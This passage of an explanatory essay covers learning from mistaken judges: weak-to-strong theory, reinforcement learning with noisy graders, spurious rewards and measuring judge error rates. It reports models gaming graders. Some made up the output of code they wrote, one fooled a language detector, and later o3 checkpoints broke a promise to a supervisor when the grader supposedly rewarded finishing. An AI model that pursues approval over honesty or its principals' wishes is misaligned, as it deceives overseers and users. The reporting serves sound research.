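*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution in Feature Space* (2022) illustrates the difference with a model that learns to detect cancer from biological measurements. The model is trained on doctors' diagnoses, which are sometimes wrong. The paper concludes that the effect of the errors depends on how they are spread across the measurements. For example, if doctors misdiagnose nearly everyone with an unusual pattern of measurements, the model has almost no correct labels to learn from for those patients, even if only 5% of all diagnoses are wrong.

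*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, deals with the extreme case, in which the teacher always gives the same input the same label. Their example is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and otherwise gives it no label. A review that calls a film "incredible rubbish" will get the wrong label every time, so any correction has to come from other reviews.

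The theory uses two concepts. A neighbourhood is a set of inputs that count as similar to a given one, such as the fluent paraphrases of a film review. Robustness means that the student gives an input the same label as its neighbours. Suppose the teacher mislabels a review but correctly labels eight of its ten paraphrases. A robust student has to give all eleven texts the same label. Training it to match the teacher therefore favours the true label, which agrees with the teacher on eight texts, over the mistaken one, which agrees on only three.

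The argument works only if the inputs the teacher mislabels have enough correctly labelled neighbours, a condition Lang and colleagues call expansion. Among inputs with the same true label, expansion of strength c means that any sufficiently large fraction u of those the teacher labels correctly has neighbours among more than a fraction c × u of those it labels wrongly. A robust student that is right about that fraction must also be right about those neighbours. With a c of 0.8, a robust student that is right about 90% of the correctly labelled inputs is also right about more than 72% of the wrongly labelled ones.

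For a student that is robust everywhere, the resulting guarantee is

student's error ≤ d + α × (1 − 1.5c),

where α is the teacher's error rate within one true class and d is the fraction of labels on which student and teacher disagree. If α is 20%, c is 0.8 and d is 16%, the student's error is at most 12%, well below the teacher's. Without expansion (c = 0), the formula gives only the obvious limit of 36%, the disagreement plus the teacher's error.

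Real students are not robust everywhere. If a student gives neighbouring inputs inconsistent labels on a fraction r of inputs, the limit rises by r × 2α ÷ (1 − 2α). If the teacher errs on 10% of a class (α = 0.1), each percentage point of such inputs adds a quarter of a point to the limit. At 40% it adds four points, at 49% it adds 49, and at 50% the formula is undefined because it divides by zero.

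Lang and colleagues therefore assume that the teacher is wrong on less than half of each true class. In the hard case, the judge is wrong on 30% of good outputs and 60% of bad ones, so the guarantee would cover only the good outputs, which are 20 in every 100. The middle case also fails the condition, because the judge approves exactly half of the bad outputs. The EduPanel experts would fail it too, with a false positive rate of 56%.

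A judge whose error rate is above that limit might still teach a model something. The theory also works on smaller pieces of a class, so it could apply to those on which the judge is usually right. Suppose the bad outputs in the hard case are of two equally common kinds, and the judge approves 30% of one kind and 90% of the other. The first kind could still meet the theory's conditions, and a student might learn to reject those outputs more reliably than the judge does. The second kind could not, so the student would get no such help with the mistakes the judge usually misses.

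Expansion also requires that the bad outputs that fool the judge resemble bad outputs that don't. Human errors will not always meet this condition. For instance, Wen and colleagues' evaluators would probably approve most programs that fail only on large integers. If the student groups programs by that flaw, the neighbours of a wrongly approved program are wrongly approved too. Training on approval could make this worse. In the earlier example, it raised the FPR to 100%, leaving no correctly labelled bad outputs for the student to learn from. Applying these results to human judges is an inference, because Lang and colleagues proved them for abstract teachers and tested them on the film rule.

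### The film-review test

Lang and colleagues ran the test on IMDb reviews. The teacher counted "incredible" and "horrible" in each review and chose the label of the more frequent word. The student was a simple classifier built on a pretrained language model's representation of the text. To estimate expansion, the researchers generated paraphrases by machine and measured how often wrongly labelled reviews had correctly labelled neighbours.

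| True label | Teacher's error | Estimated expansion (c) | Predicted limit on student's error | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student's errors are the worst from five training runs. On negative reviews, the student made less than half as many errors as its teacher. On positive reviews, it did slightly worse than the teacher, as the theory had predicted it might. A model can therefore fail to improve on its labels even when well under half of them are wrong. The error rate may not be the only reason, since expansion was also weaker for positive reviews, and a single pair of results can't separate the two.

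How the student represents text also matters. Lang and colleagues note that a student given only word counts could rely entirely on "incredible" and "horrible", copy the rule perfectly and learn nothing more. The pretrained representation made such copying harder because reviews with similar meanings had similar representations, even when their wording differed.

The student also did fairly well on reviews that had no label because they contained neither word or equal numbers of both. Its error on these reviews was at most 16% for negative ones and 29% for positive ones. This suggests that a judge could decline to label the hardest outputs and let the model extend what it learned from the rest. But the guarantee for unlabelled inputs again requires that they resemble labelled ones, and that the teacher is right about most of the examples it labels in each class.

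### A judge calibrated on easy work

People often learn to judge one kind of work and then have to judge another. Liu and colleagues studied a similar mismatch, in which a teacher learns from correctly labelled photographs, such as those in Waterbirds, and then labels new photographs for a student. The share of photographs from minority groups may differ between the two sets.

In their theory both models are linear, and both can represent the correct answer. The teacher errs because it learned from few and noisy examples and because its representation entangles the bird with the background. The student separates the two better. If the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data, the part of each model's error that comes from the spurious feature is proportional to a squared difference:

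- for the teacher, (minority share in the test data − minority share in the teacher's data)²;
- for the student, (minority share in the student's data − minority share in the teacher's data)².

The student's gain over its teacher therefore shrinks with the square of the gap between their minority shares. If the minority share is 40% in the teacher's data, 10% in the student's and 50% in the test, the teacher's term is 0.1² = 0.01 and the student's is 0.3² = 0.09, nine times as large. The student still averages out some of the teacher's random error, but if the two groups look different enough, this is too small an advantage, and the student ends up worse than its teacher even with unlimited pseudolabels.

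Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with pretrained image models on four datasets, including Waterbirds. They trained some teachers on the original, skewed data, and the students of these teachers outperformed them when the students' data had the same skew. The gain shrank as the students' data became more balanced. Balancing the data is a standard remedy for spurious features, but here it also gave the students more of the examples that the teacher was least prepared to label.

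A human judge who learned from easy work may be in the teacher's position. If polish and correctness disagree in 10% of the answers the judge learned from and in 40% of the answers on harder work, the gap is 0.3. If the theory carries over, a model trained on the judge's verdicts about the harder work would gain much less than one trained on verdicts about familiar work. This comparison is an inference. The theory covers a teacher who could represent the right answer but lacks data, whereas a judge out of their depth may be unable to recognise the right answer at all.

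The comparison also does not apply when polish and correctness disagree in more than half of the hard answers. Liu and colleagues define the minority share as at most one half, and their experiments vary it only up to that point. At 60%, for example, the gap would be even larger, so it would be surprising if the student did better, but neither their theorem nor their experiments cover this case.

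### When the wrong answer prevails

A robust student's success depends on most neighbouring texts being labelled correctly. Suppose that in the earlier example the rule had also mislabelled eight of the ten paraphrases. A student that gives all eleven texts the same label would then match nine of the rule's labels if it chose the wrong label, but only two if it chose the right one. Its tendency to label similar texts alike, which corrected isolated mistakes, would now spread the mistake to the two texts that the rule had labelled correctly.

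A simple calculation, again the author's own, shows the size of the effect. Suppose outputs fall into groups of similar outputs, each group either all good or all bad, and a model gives each output the judge's majority verdict for its group. Suppose also that the judge's errors within a group are independent.

| Outputs | Error of a single verdict | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
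| Bad outputs, easy case | 20% | 6% | less than 0.1% |
| Good outputs, hard case | 30% | 16% | 2% |
| Bad outputs, middle case | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Bad outputs, hard case | 60% | 68% | 85% |

In the hard case, the error rate rises from 54% with single verdicts to 68% with groups of 25. With very large groups, the model would approve everything and be wrong on 80% of outputs. But a cut-off of 65% approvals would get nearly every output in those groups right, because about 70% of the verdicts are approvals if the outputs are good and about 60% if they are bad. Whether pooling similar outputs helps or harms therefore depends on where the developer puts the cut-off. This calculation assumes that errors are scattered within each group. If the judge always approves a certain kind of bad output, no cut-off will help.

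Confidence-based methods carry a similar risk. Burns and colleagues' confidence loss helped when GPT-4 was often right where its small supervisor was wrong. If a student model has already learned a prevailing error from its labels, rewarding confidence in its own predictions would reinforce that error.

Such a method can depend on the circumstances, as Liu and colleagues' remedy for mismatched data shows. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they retrain the student on only the examples where it is most confident. They also use a loss that penalises the student less for confident predictions that differ from the pseudolabel. The method raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. On Waterbirds, the average relative improvement was 7% in overall accuracy and 21% in worst-group accuracy.

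When the teacher had learned from skewed data and the student's data was balanced, the method removed a disproportionate number of minority examples. According to the theory, this helps because it brings the student's data closer to the teacher's mix. In that case, the student could still find the correct pattern. If most labels were wrong, the student might be most confident about examples that fit the error, and the same filter would discard the exceptions that could have corrected it. Liu and colleagues mention some precedent for such a reversal in earlier work by Nam and colleagues, where the same loss amplified a bias when applied to correctly labelled data with a spurious feature. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss plays a different role in their own method, because the labels are pseudolabels and the student retrains only on the confident examples.

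Giving extra weight to high-loss examples does harm when most of them are the judge's mistakes. It would help when most labels are wrong and the model has learned the errors, because the examples with the highest loss are then more likely to be the correctly labeled ones.

| Method | If most labels on similar inputs are right | If most labels on similar inputs are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with neighbours | Corrects isolated errors | Spreads the prevailing error |
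| Confidence loss | Helps the student overrule bad labels | May make the student surer of the error |
| Retraining on confident examples | Removes doubtful labels | May remove the correct labels |
| Extra weight on high-loss examples | Strengthens the judge's mistakes | May strengthen the correct labels |

The right-hand column is inferred from what each method favours, and the experiments described here did not test it. It is also too pessimistic for a model in which pretraining has made the truth more salient than human opinion, because a confidence loss could help such a model avoid learning a popular mistake even when thousands of labels repeat it.

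A developer therefore needs information from outside the labels to know which column applies. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) uses a small set of correct labels for this purpose. It addresses corruption so severe that a classifier trained on the corrupted labels would predict wrong labels with high confidence. If errors are random, a few hundred trusted good outputs and as many trusted bad ones would be enough to estimate a judge's TPR and FPR roughly and set a better cut-off.

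The trusted examples have to be as difficult as the work being judged. Suppose a developer can verify only easy outputs and uses them to estimate the judge's error rates. The best cut-off for easy work is 55% approval. On hard work, the judge approves even bad outputs 60% of the time, so a model using the 55% cut-off would approve every output.

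## Does reinforcement learning on human approval fail when most judgments are wrong?

Reinforcement learning can improve a model even when most of the judge's verdicts are wrong, as long as the judge approves good outputs more often than bad ones. In the hard case, where 54% of verdicts are wrong, a model trained to predict the more likely verdict would approve everything. Reinforcement learning avoids this failure because it compares outputs with each other and needs no cut-off. But it also changes what the model produces, so the model may drift towards whatever kind of bad output the judge approves most often.

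### How training compares outputs

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common method. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, and each gets a reward, here 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. GRPO calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the group's rewards vary. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

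Suppose the judge approves five of eight outputs. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each approved output has an advantage of about 0.8 and each rejected one about −1.3. If the judge approves all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A judge's general leniency therefore matters less than whether the judge approves good outputs more often than bad ones.

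### Why the sign of J decides the direction

If a fraction b of outputs is bad, the average reward is again TPR − J × b. A good output earns TPR on average, which is J × b above the group's average. A bad output earns FPR on average, which is J × (1 − b) below it. Dividing by the standard deviation σ makes the gap between their average advantages J/σ.

From this gap, *Rate or Fate?* derives an equation for how quickly the bad fraction changes during training:

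rate of change of b = −η × (J/σ) × [b(1 − b)]²,

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive as long as the model produces both good and bad outputs, so the sign of J determines the direction. Bad outputs die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. If J is zero, there is no systematic change.

The factor b(1 − b) appears twice, once because learning requires both good and bad outputs to compare, and once because a probability close to 0 or 1 is hard to change. Learning is therefore slow when nearly all outputs are good or nearly all are bad. If the model produces no good outputs on a task, learning never starts, however accurate the judge is.

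A smaller J slows improvement. The author calculates from this equation that training with the hard-case judge, whose J is 0.1, takes about ten times as many steps as training with a perfect judge to raise a model from 20% good outputs to 80%. The simple model therefore predicts that outputs still improve, but slowly, when most judgments are wrong at the start.

Two practical details complicate this prediction. With only a few outputs per prompt, chance can outweigh a small J for long stretches of training. Developers also often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With that penalty, bad outputs become rarer when J is positive and more common when J is negative, but in both cases the model still produces some good outputs and some bad ones.

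### An experiment with random errors

To test the prediction, *Rate or Fate?* used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and about 10,000 Python problems. The researchers ran tests on each program and randomly flipped the results, with one fixed probability for correct programs and another for incorrect ones. They trained the model five times under each condition, for 1,410 steps. Before training, it solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt.

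| J | FPR | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

In the third row, the model improved even though errors were in the majority by every measure. If the training problems were as hard as the separate set, about 61% of all judgments were wrong at the start, 70% of bad programs passed, and about 83% of approved programs were bad.

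The fourth row has the same J, but only about 9% of judgments were wrong at the start. The model gained more, though not by as much as the difference in error rates might suggest. The equation predicts faster early learning in this condition because approvals are rare, which lowers σ and gives each approval more weight. J/σ starts at about 1.6, compared with 0.7 when 70% of bad programs pass.

The experiment supports the prediction about direction better than the prediction that noisy training eventually matches the result of clean training, because no noisy run caught up with the clean one in the time available. The collapse at a J of −0.1 was also much larger than such a small J would suggest. This may be because failing models wrote longer answers, which the software cut off and scored as zero, pushing the effective J even lower.

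### What the average hides

In that experiment, every wrong program had the same chance of approval. A human judge with a blind spot might instead approve one kind of bad output every time and another kind never. The following example, which is the author's own, has the same initial rates as the hard case:

- 20% of outputs are good, and the judge approves 70% of them.
- 48% are bad outputs of a kind the judge always approves.
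- 32% are bad outputs of a kind the judge never approves.

Of every 100 outputs, 80 are bad and the judge approves 48 of those, so the FPR is 60% and J is 0.1. The calculation approximates training in rounds. Each round multiplies the share of each kind of output by e (about 2.72) raised to the power of its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. This simplifies an update rule in *Rate or Fate?* by leaving out the standard deviation, which affects only how fast the shares change.

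| Round | Good | Bad, always approved | Bad, never approved | Approval rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 48% | 32% | 62% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 20% | 64% | 16% | 78% | −0.10 |
| 2 | 17% | 76% | 7% | 88% | −0.22 |
| 5 | 8% | 91% | 0.4% | 97% | −0.30 |
| 10 | 2% | 98% | less than 0.1% | 99% | −0.30 |

At first, good outputs are approved slightly more often than average, and their share rises to 20.4%. But as the never-approved outputs disappear, the average approval rate climbs past 70%, and the share of good outputs starts to fall. The FPR approaches 100% while the TPR stays at 70%, so J falls below zero even though the judge has not changed. Under the GRPO equations themselves, which favour outputs that are already common, the good share falls from the start, even while J is positive.

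The proof that a positive J eliminates bad outputs doesn't apply to this example because it assumes that the judge approves every kind of bad output at the same rate. When the rates differ, good outputs can eventually replace all bad ones only if the judge approves good outputs more often than any kind of bad output the model can produce. If the judge in the example approved all good outputs, their share would rise to 29% and stay there, because the judge also always approves one kind of bad output.

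Making errors rare delays the problem but doesn't remove it. In the easy case, the judge approves 90% of good outputs and 2 of the 10 bad ones. If those two are of a kind the judge always approves, that kind will eventually overtake the good outputs, but only after about 38 rounds. With a perfect judge, a model would go from 20% to 80% good outputs in about three rounds. A developer who stops training early may therefore get most of the benefit before the blind spot does much harm.

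### Experiments with predictable errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of predictable grading errors by training two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers. The automatic grader had the right answers but also a deliberate flaw. With a flawless grader, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

| Flaw in the grader | Result |
|---|---|
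| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Approves answers close to the right one | Improvement stalls |
| Approves anything containing "Certainly" | Improvement stalls |
| Approves anything containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

When the grader accepted close answers, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every output then earned the full reward, so the model had little to learn from. The two keywords had different effects because they came with different habits. A model can write "Certainly" and still calculate correctly, but to earn approval with "python", the models wrote code they could not run and made up its output.

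Wrong rejections did less damage because a model can often learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words. Both then improved at arithmetic.

The initial error rate did not reliably predict the models' final accuracy. Egashira and colleagues changed the grader to accept close answers on only one side of the correct answer instead of both. This lowered the initial false positive rate, but the models ended up less accurate, probably because the rewards now pushed them to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

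Except in the tests with wrong rejections, these graders approved every correct answer, so a bad output could at best tie with a good one. That may be why, when Egashira and colleagues tried various three-token phrases as triggers, those that were uncommon at first and accompanied wrong answers usually became rarer during training. A judge who rejects some good outputs gives a larger advantage to mistakes that are always approved.

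### Tests with natural gaps

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that already existed in a set of tests rather than planting them. MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them every time. A later project added about a hundred tests per problem. Zhang trained two sets of copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 problems, rewarding one set for passing the original tests and the other for passing the added ones. Zhang fixed the main predictions and analyses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

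Misleading programs, which passed the original tests but failed the added ones, did not become significantly more common during training. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. On problems not used in training, models trained with the thorough tests scored only 0.2 percentage points higher, and a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely according to the statistical analysis.

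These averages hid a large difference between problems. Before training, Zhang had the original model write 16 programs for each problem and flagged problems where some programs passed the original tests but failed the added ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on flagged problems failed the added tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. A check that took little compute had therefore identified in advance where most of the undeserved reward would go. In a closer audit, only about half of the failing programs were judged to be really wrong, and in many other cases the added tests were at fault.

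Two other small models showed the same concentration. Zhang later trained them for 800 steps instead of 400 and still found no growth, although the test on one of them could easily have missed a moderate increase. Before training, the models already produced the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching new ones.

The result resembles the tie in the example above. A correct program and a wrong one that passes earn the same reward, so training does little to favor either. The danger would be greater if wrong programs passed more often than correct ones. That could happen with human judges, who may reject a correct but unfamiliar solution and accept a conventional one with a hidden flaw. Zhang's models and problems were also small, and larger models on longer tasks may find gaps that these models could not.

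### When wrong rewards raise scores

Training on wrong rewards has sometimes raised test scores, which seems to contradict the prediction for a negative J. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. In one condition, they chose questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded only that answer. J was negative because the grader rejected every correct answer and approved some wrong ones.

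Wrong rewards raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 24.1 percentage points, from 49.4% to 73.5%. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points and random rewards by 21.4. Wrong and random rewards rarely helped models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, and made some of them worse.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing habit of working through problems by writing Python code, which it could not run. It was right 61% of the time when it wrote code and 28% when it did not. Training on wrong or random rewards raised the frequency of this habit from 65% to over 90%. Rewarding the word "python" alone also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models, but the same rule ruined the models that Egashira and colleagues trained on decimal sums. The effect of a bad reward thus depends on how well the behavior that earns it works on the task.

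But random rewards don't favour any habit, so the gains from them need a further explanation. The revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards* points to clipping, a limit in GRPO on how far one update can change the probability of an output. Clipping introduces a small bias towards outputs that were already likely. When the researchers removed it, random rewards no longer produced consistent gains. They suggest that rewarding wrong answers helped because many were close to the right ones, so the reward still encouraged mostly correct reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise argues that random rewards with clipping mainly affect how varied a model's outputs are, and give no useful information about which are correct.

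Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the test problems were in the model's training data. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the remaining text exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed any. They also generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on these. Random rewards made training unstable, and reversing every verdict quickly destroyed the model's ability, as the theory predicts for a J of −1. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the model that appear to switch it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

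These explanations are compatible. Clipping can push a model towards its existing habits, which raises the score if those habits include useful methods or memorised solutions. Neither is dependable on new tasks beyond human competence, where the model may have no reliable method and nobody has published the answers.

### Learning to side with the grader

A model could also learn to pursue approval itself. As long as the grader is right, it behaves just like a model trying to do good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in checkpoints (saved copies) from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

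The researchers made the grader's wishes conflict with other people's. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents describing a grader that preferred one style of Python code and users who preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies write code in the style their grader supposedly prefers, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'. The researchers also created conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader and fictional EU laws.

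Later checkpoints sided more with the grader on average across 14 coding evaluations. This trend was clear on two of the four evaluations the researchers examined most closely and mixed on the other two. The checkpoints' choices between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to every preference they read about.

In one experiment on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and finishing a task.

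| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late checkpoint could therefore look either more or less honest than the early one, depending on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

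Later checkpoints might also have absorbed the documents better or had more time to recall them while reasoning. Højmark and colleagues examined these and other possibilities and found that none adequately explained the results. They first tested the method on models deliberately trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified the right party, but it often failed for the model trained to please users.

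This experiment did not vary how often the grader was wrong, so it doesn't show that frequent errors cause the tendency. That may make the result more worrying, because a model trained on tasks where errors are rare could still learn to pursue approval, and this would be visible only on tasks where its judges are easily fooled.

### Human judges and automatic stand-ins

None of the training runs described above tested human judgments. The closest evidence comes from the reading experiments of Wen and colleagues, who used human judgments both to build the reward and to measure the result.

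| Experiment | What supplied the reward | Errors in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Python problems in *Rate or Fate?* | Automatic tests | Random, added by the researchers |
| Decimal sums by Egashira and colleagues | An automatic grader | Random or predictable, added by the researchers |
| MBPP problems by Zhang | Automatic tests | Predictable, already in the tests |
| Mathematics by Shao and colleagues | Automatic or random rewards | Added by the researchers |
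| The o3 run studied by Højmark and colleagues | Graders used in OpenAI's training | Not measured |
| Reading task by Wen and colleagues | A reward model trained on people's verdicts | Whatever the reward model learned from people, plus its own |

In the reading experiment, J turned negative during training, much as in the always-approved example, although the shortened passages may be partly to blame.

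Human raters are less consistent than a set of tests. A tired rater may reject today what they approved yesterday, which would make human errors more like the random flips in the Python experiment. But a reward model trained on many verdicts averages out much of that inconsistency and keeps the blind spots that raters share. The same mistake can then earn a high score every time the model being trained makes it, even if individual raters would sometimes have caught it.

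## How can one tell whether errors are still rare?

A developer who wants to train a model on human verdicts needs to know how often those verdicts are wrong. Counting the errors requires a better judge, and none exists for the hardest tasks. The developer can still measure what share of the work judges approve and how often they agree with each other, but neither figure is enough to establish the error rate.

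In the hard case, 20% of outputs are good and the judge approves 62% of all outputs. A judge would also approve 62% if 90% of outputs were good and the judge approved 65% of those and 35% of the bad ones. Bad outputs make up 77% of the approved outputs in the first situation and about 6% in the second.

Agreement has a different weakness, which is that judges who agree completely may still have made any number of errors. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points this out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, noting that only disagreement proves somebody is wrong. Two judges who disagree about 20 of 100 outputs have made at least 20 errors between them, but if they agree about all 100, both could be right every time or wrong every time. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), for example, three AI judges agreed with each other far more than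 human annotators did, but their shared pattern differed from human judgment.

Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, give an example of an error that can repeat. Someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. A reasonable database query returns 2, but the true answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in the location column years ago. A model that answers five times can make this mistake every time, so its answers can agree and all be wrong. Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right. On one set of database questions, agreement among five attempts ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

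### Correcting the approval rate

A developer who knows the judge's TPR and FPR can work backwards from the approval rate to p, the share of good outputs. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI judges. The approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, so

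p = (approval rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

In the hard case, this gives (0.62 − 0.60) ÷ (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.20, which is correct. But if the developer assumes the FPR is 57% instead of 60%, the estimate almost doubles.

| Assumed FPR | Estimated p, easy case | Estimated p, hard case |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too low | 90.4% | 38% |
| Correct | 90% | 20% |
| 1 point too high | 89.9% | 11% |

The estimate is least stable when J, its denominator, is close to zero. Each percentage point of small error in the FPR moves the estimate by about (1 − p)/J points, which is 0.14 in the easy case and 8 in the hard case. In the hard case, an FPR of 63% would give an impossible estimate of −14%, so we would at least know that one of the inputs is wrong.

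If a judge approves everything, J is zero and the formula divides by zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of work by AI agents in which an AI judge reported no failures, and concludes that such a result puts no limit on the true failure rate without independent human data.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of good and bad outputs changes, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same, which they may not. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well one AI judge assessed two models' answers to biology questions. J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Fiedler also found a case where correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates for only one of them made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence.

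Training on approval can change the rates too. Suppose a developer measures the middle-case judge before training, when 50% of outputs are good, the TPR is 80% and the FPR is 50%. Training then turns half of the errors the judge used to catch into errors it misses. Approval rises from 65% to 77.5%, and a developer using the old rates would estimate that 92% of outputs are good, when the true share is still 50%.

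### How many true labels can a judge save?

Measuring the judge's error rates can take more work than checking the outputs directly. The author calculates from Lee and colleagues' variance formula that a developer would need to verify about 120 outputs in the easy case and 12,000 in the hard case to estimate p to within about ten percentage points. This assumes that half the outputs are good and that the developer knows the approval rate exactly. Counting the good outputs in a verified random sample would give the same precision with about 35 outputs in the easy case and 60 in the hard case. The correction is therefore most useful when the developer can get the error rates with less work, for instance from earlier studies.

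A developer can also combine a few true labels with many cheap verdicts. The verified sample shows how far the judge's approval rate is from the true share of good outputs, and the developer adjusts the approval rate on the larger set by that amount. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that a weighted version of this method is the best possible for yes-or-no verdicts, among methods that are right on average and ignore the content of the outputs. Even with unlimited verdicts, the developer still needs a fraction 1 − ρ² of the true labels, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and the truth. In terms of the judge's rates,

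ρ² = J² × p(1 − p) ÷ [a(1 − a)],

where a is the approval rate.

| Case | ρ² | True labels needed in place of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.31 | 69 |
| Middle | 0.10 | 90 |
| Hard | 0.007 | 99 |

Their main theorem covers judges who are right at least half the time but no more often than the model they judge. For these judges, ρ² is at most one half, so using their verdicts can reduce the number of true labels needed by at most half. The theorem covers the easy case, where the judge is right about 89% of outputs and 90% of outputs are good. It doesn't cover the hard case, because the judge there is right less than half the time, but the formula shows that the verdicts save almost no labels in that case either.

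The limit applies to crowd workers as well as AI judges. It may not hold when judging is much easier than doing the task, as with checking an anagram. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, savings exceeded one half only when strong models judged a much weaker one.

A weak judge can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. A perfect model would score 80%. A worse model that shares half of the judge's mistakes and makes no others would score 90%.

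### Planted flaws

Researchers can insert errors into correct work and count how many a judge misses, as Dong and colleagues did with EduPanel's scores. The judge's FPR for these planted errors may differ from its FPR for errors a model makes by itself.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested AI reviewers on real and planted bugs in the same set of hardware designs. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones, so an estimate based on the planted bugs would have put the FPR at 1.8% instead of 5.6%. This may be because each planted bug changed a single visible symbol, while a language model had written the code around each real bug to look right. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found a similar gap in scientific papers. Every AI review system it tested did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions. Human raters who read a sample of the planted passages thought that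 about a third did not flow naturally.

There is less evidence about human judges. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 programming students who had to fix faulty AI-written code. The students succeeded more often on the next attempt when the researchers had planted the bug than when the fault came from the student's own prompt. The students already knew that the code had failed its tests, so the study did not measure how well they could detect errors.

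Results also depend on which errors researchers plant and keep. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. AI reviewers together caught 93, and all seven they missed were deletions of information. *FLAWS* (2025) filtered out planted errors that were too easy to find and kept only 7% of those written by GPT-5. Planted errors can therefore be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

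*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five collections of long solutions with known flaws, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts confirmed which solutions were correct and, in most of the collections, described the errors in the others. The flaws in the medical collection are all mistakes that AI models made without being asked to. Experts wrote the flawed solutions in the science collection, and a model wrote those in the mathematics collection.

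The medical questions were hard for people. A single clinician separated correct from flawed solutions with an F1 score of 0.55, where 1 is perfect. (F1 combines the share of approved solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions approved.) Approving every solution would have scored about 0.44, and the best AI model scored 0.94. The researchers selected difficult questions, so these scores are weak evidence of performance on ordinary medical questions.

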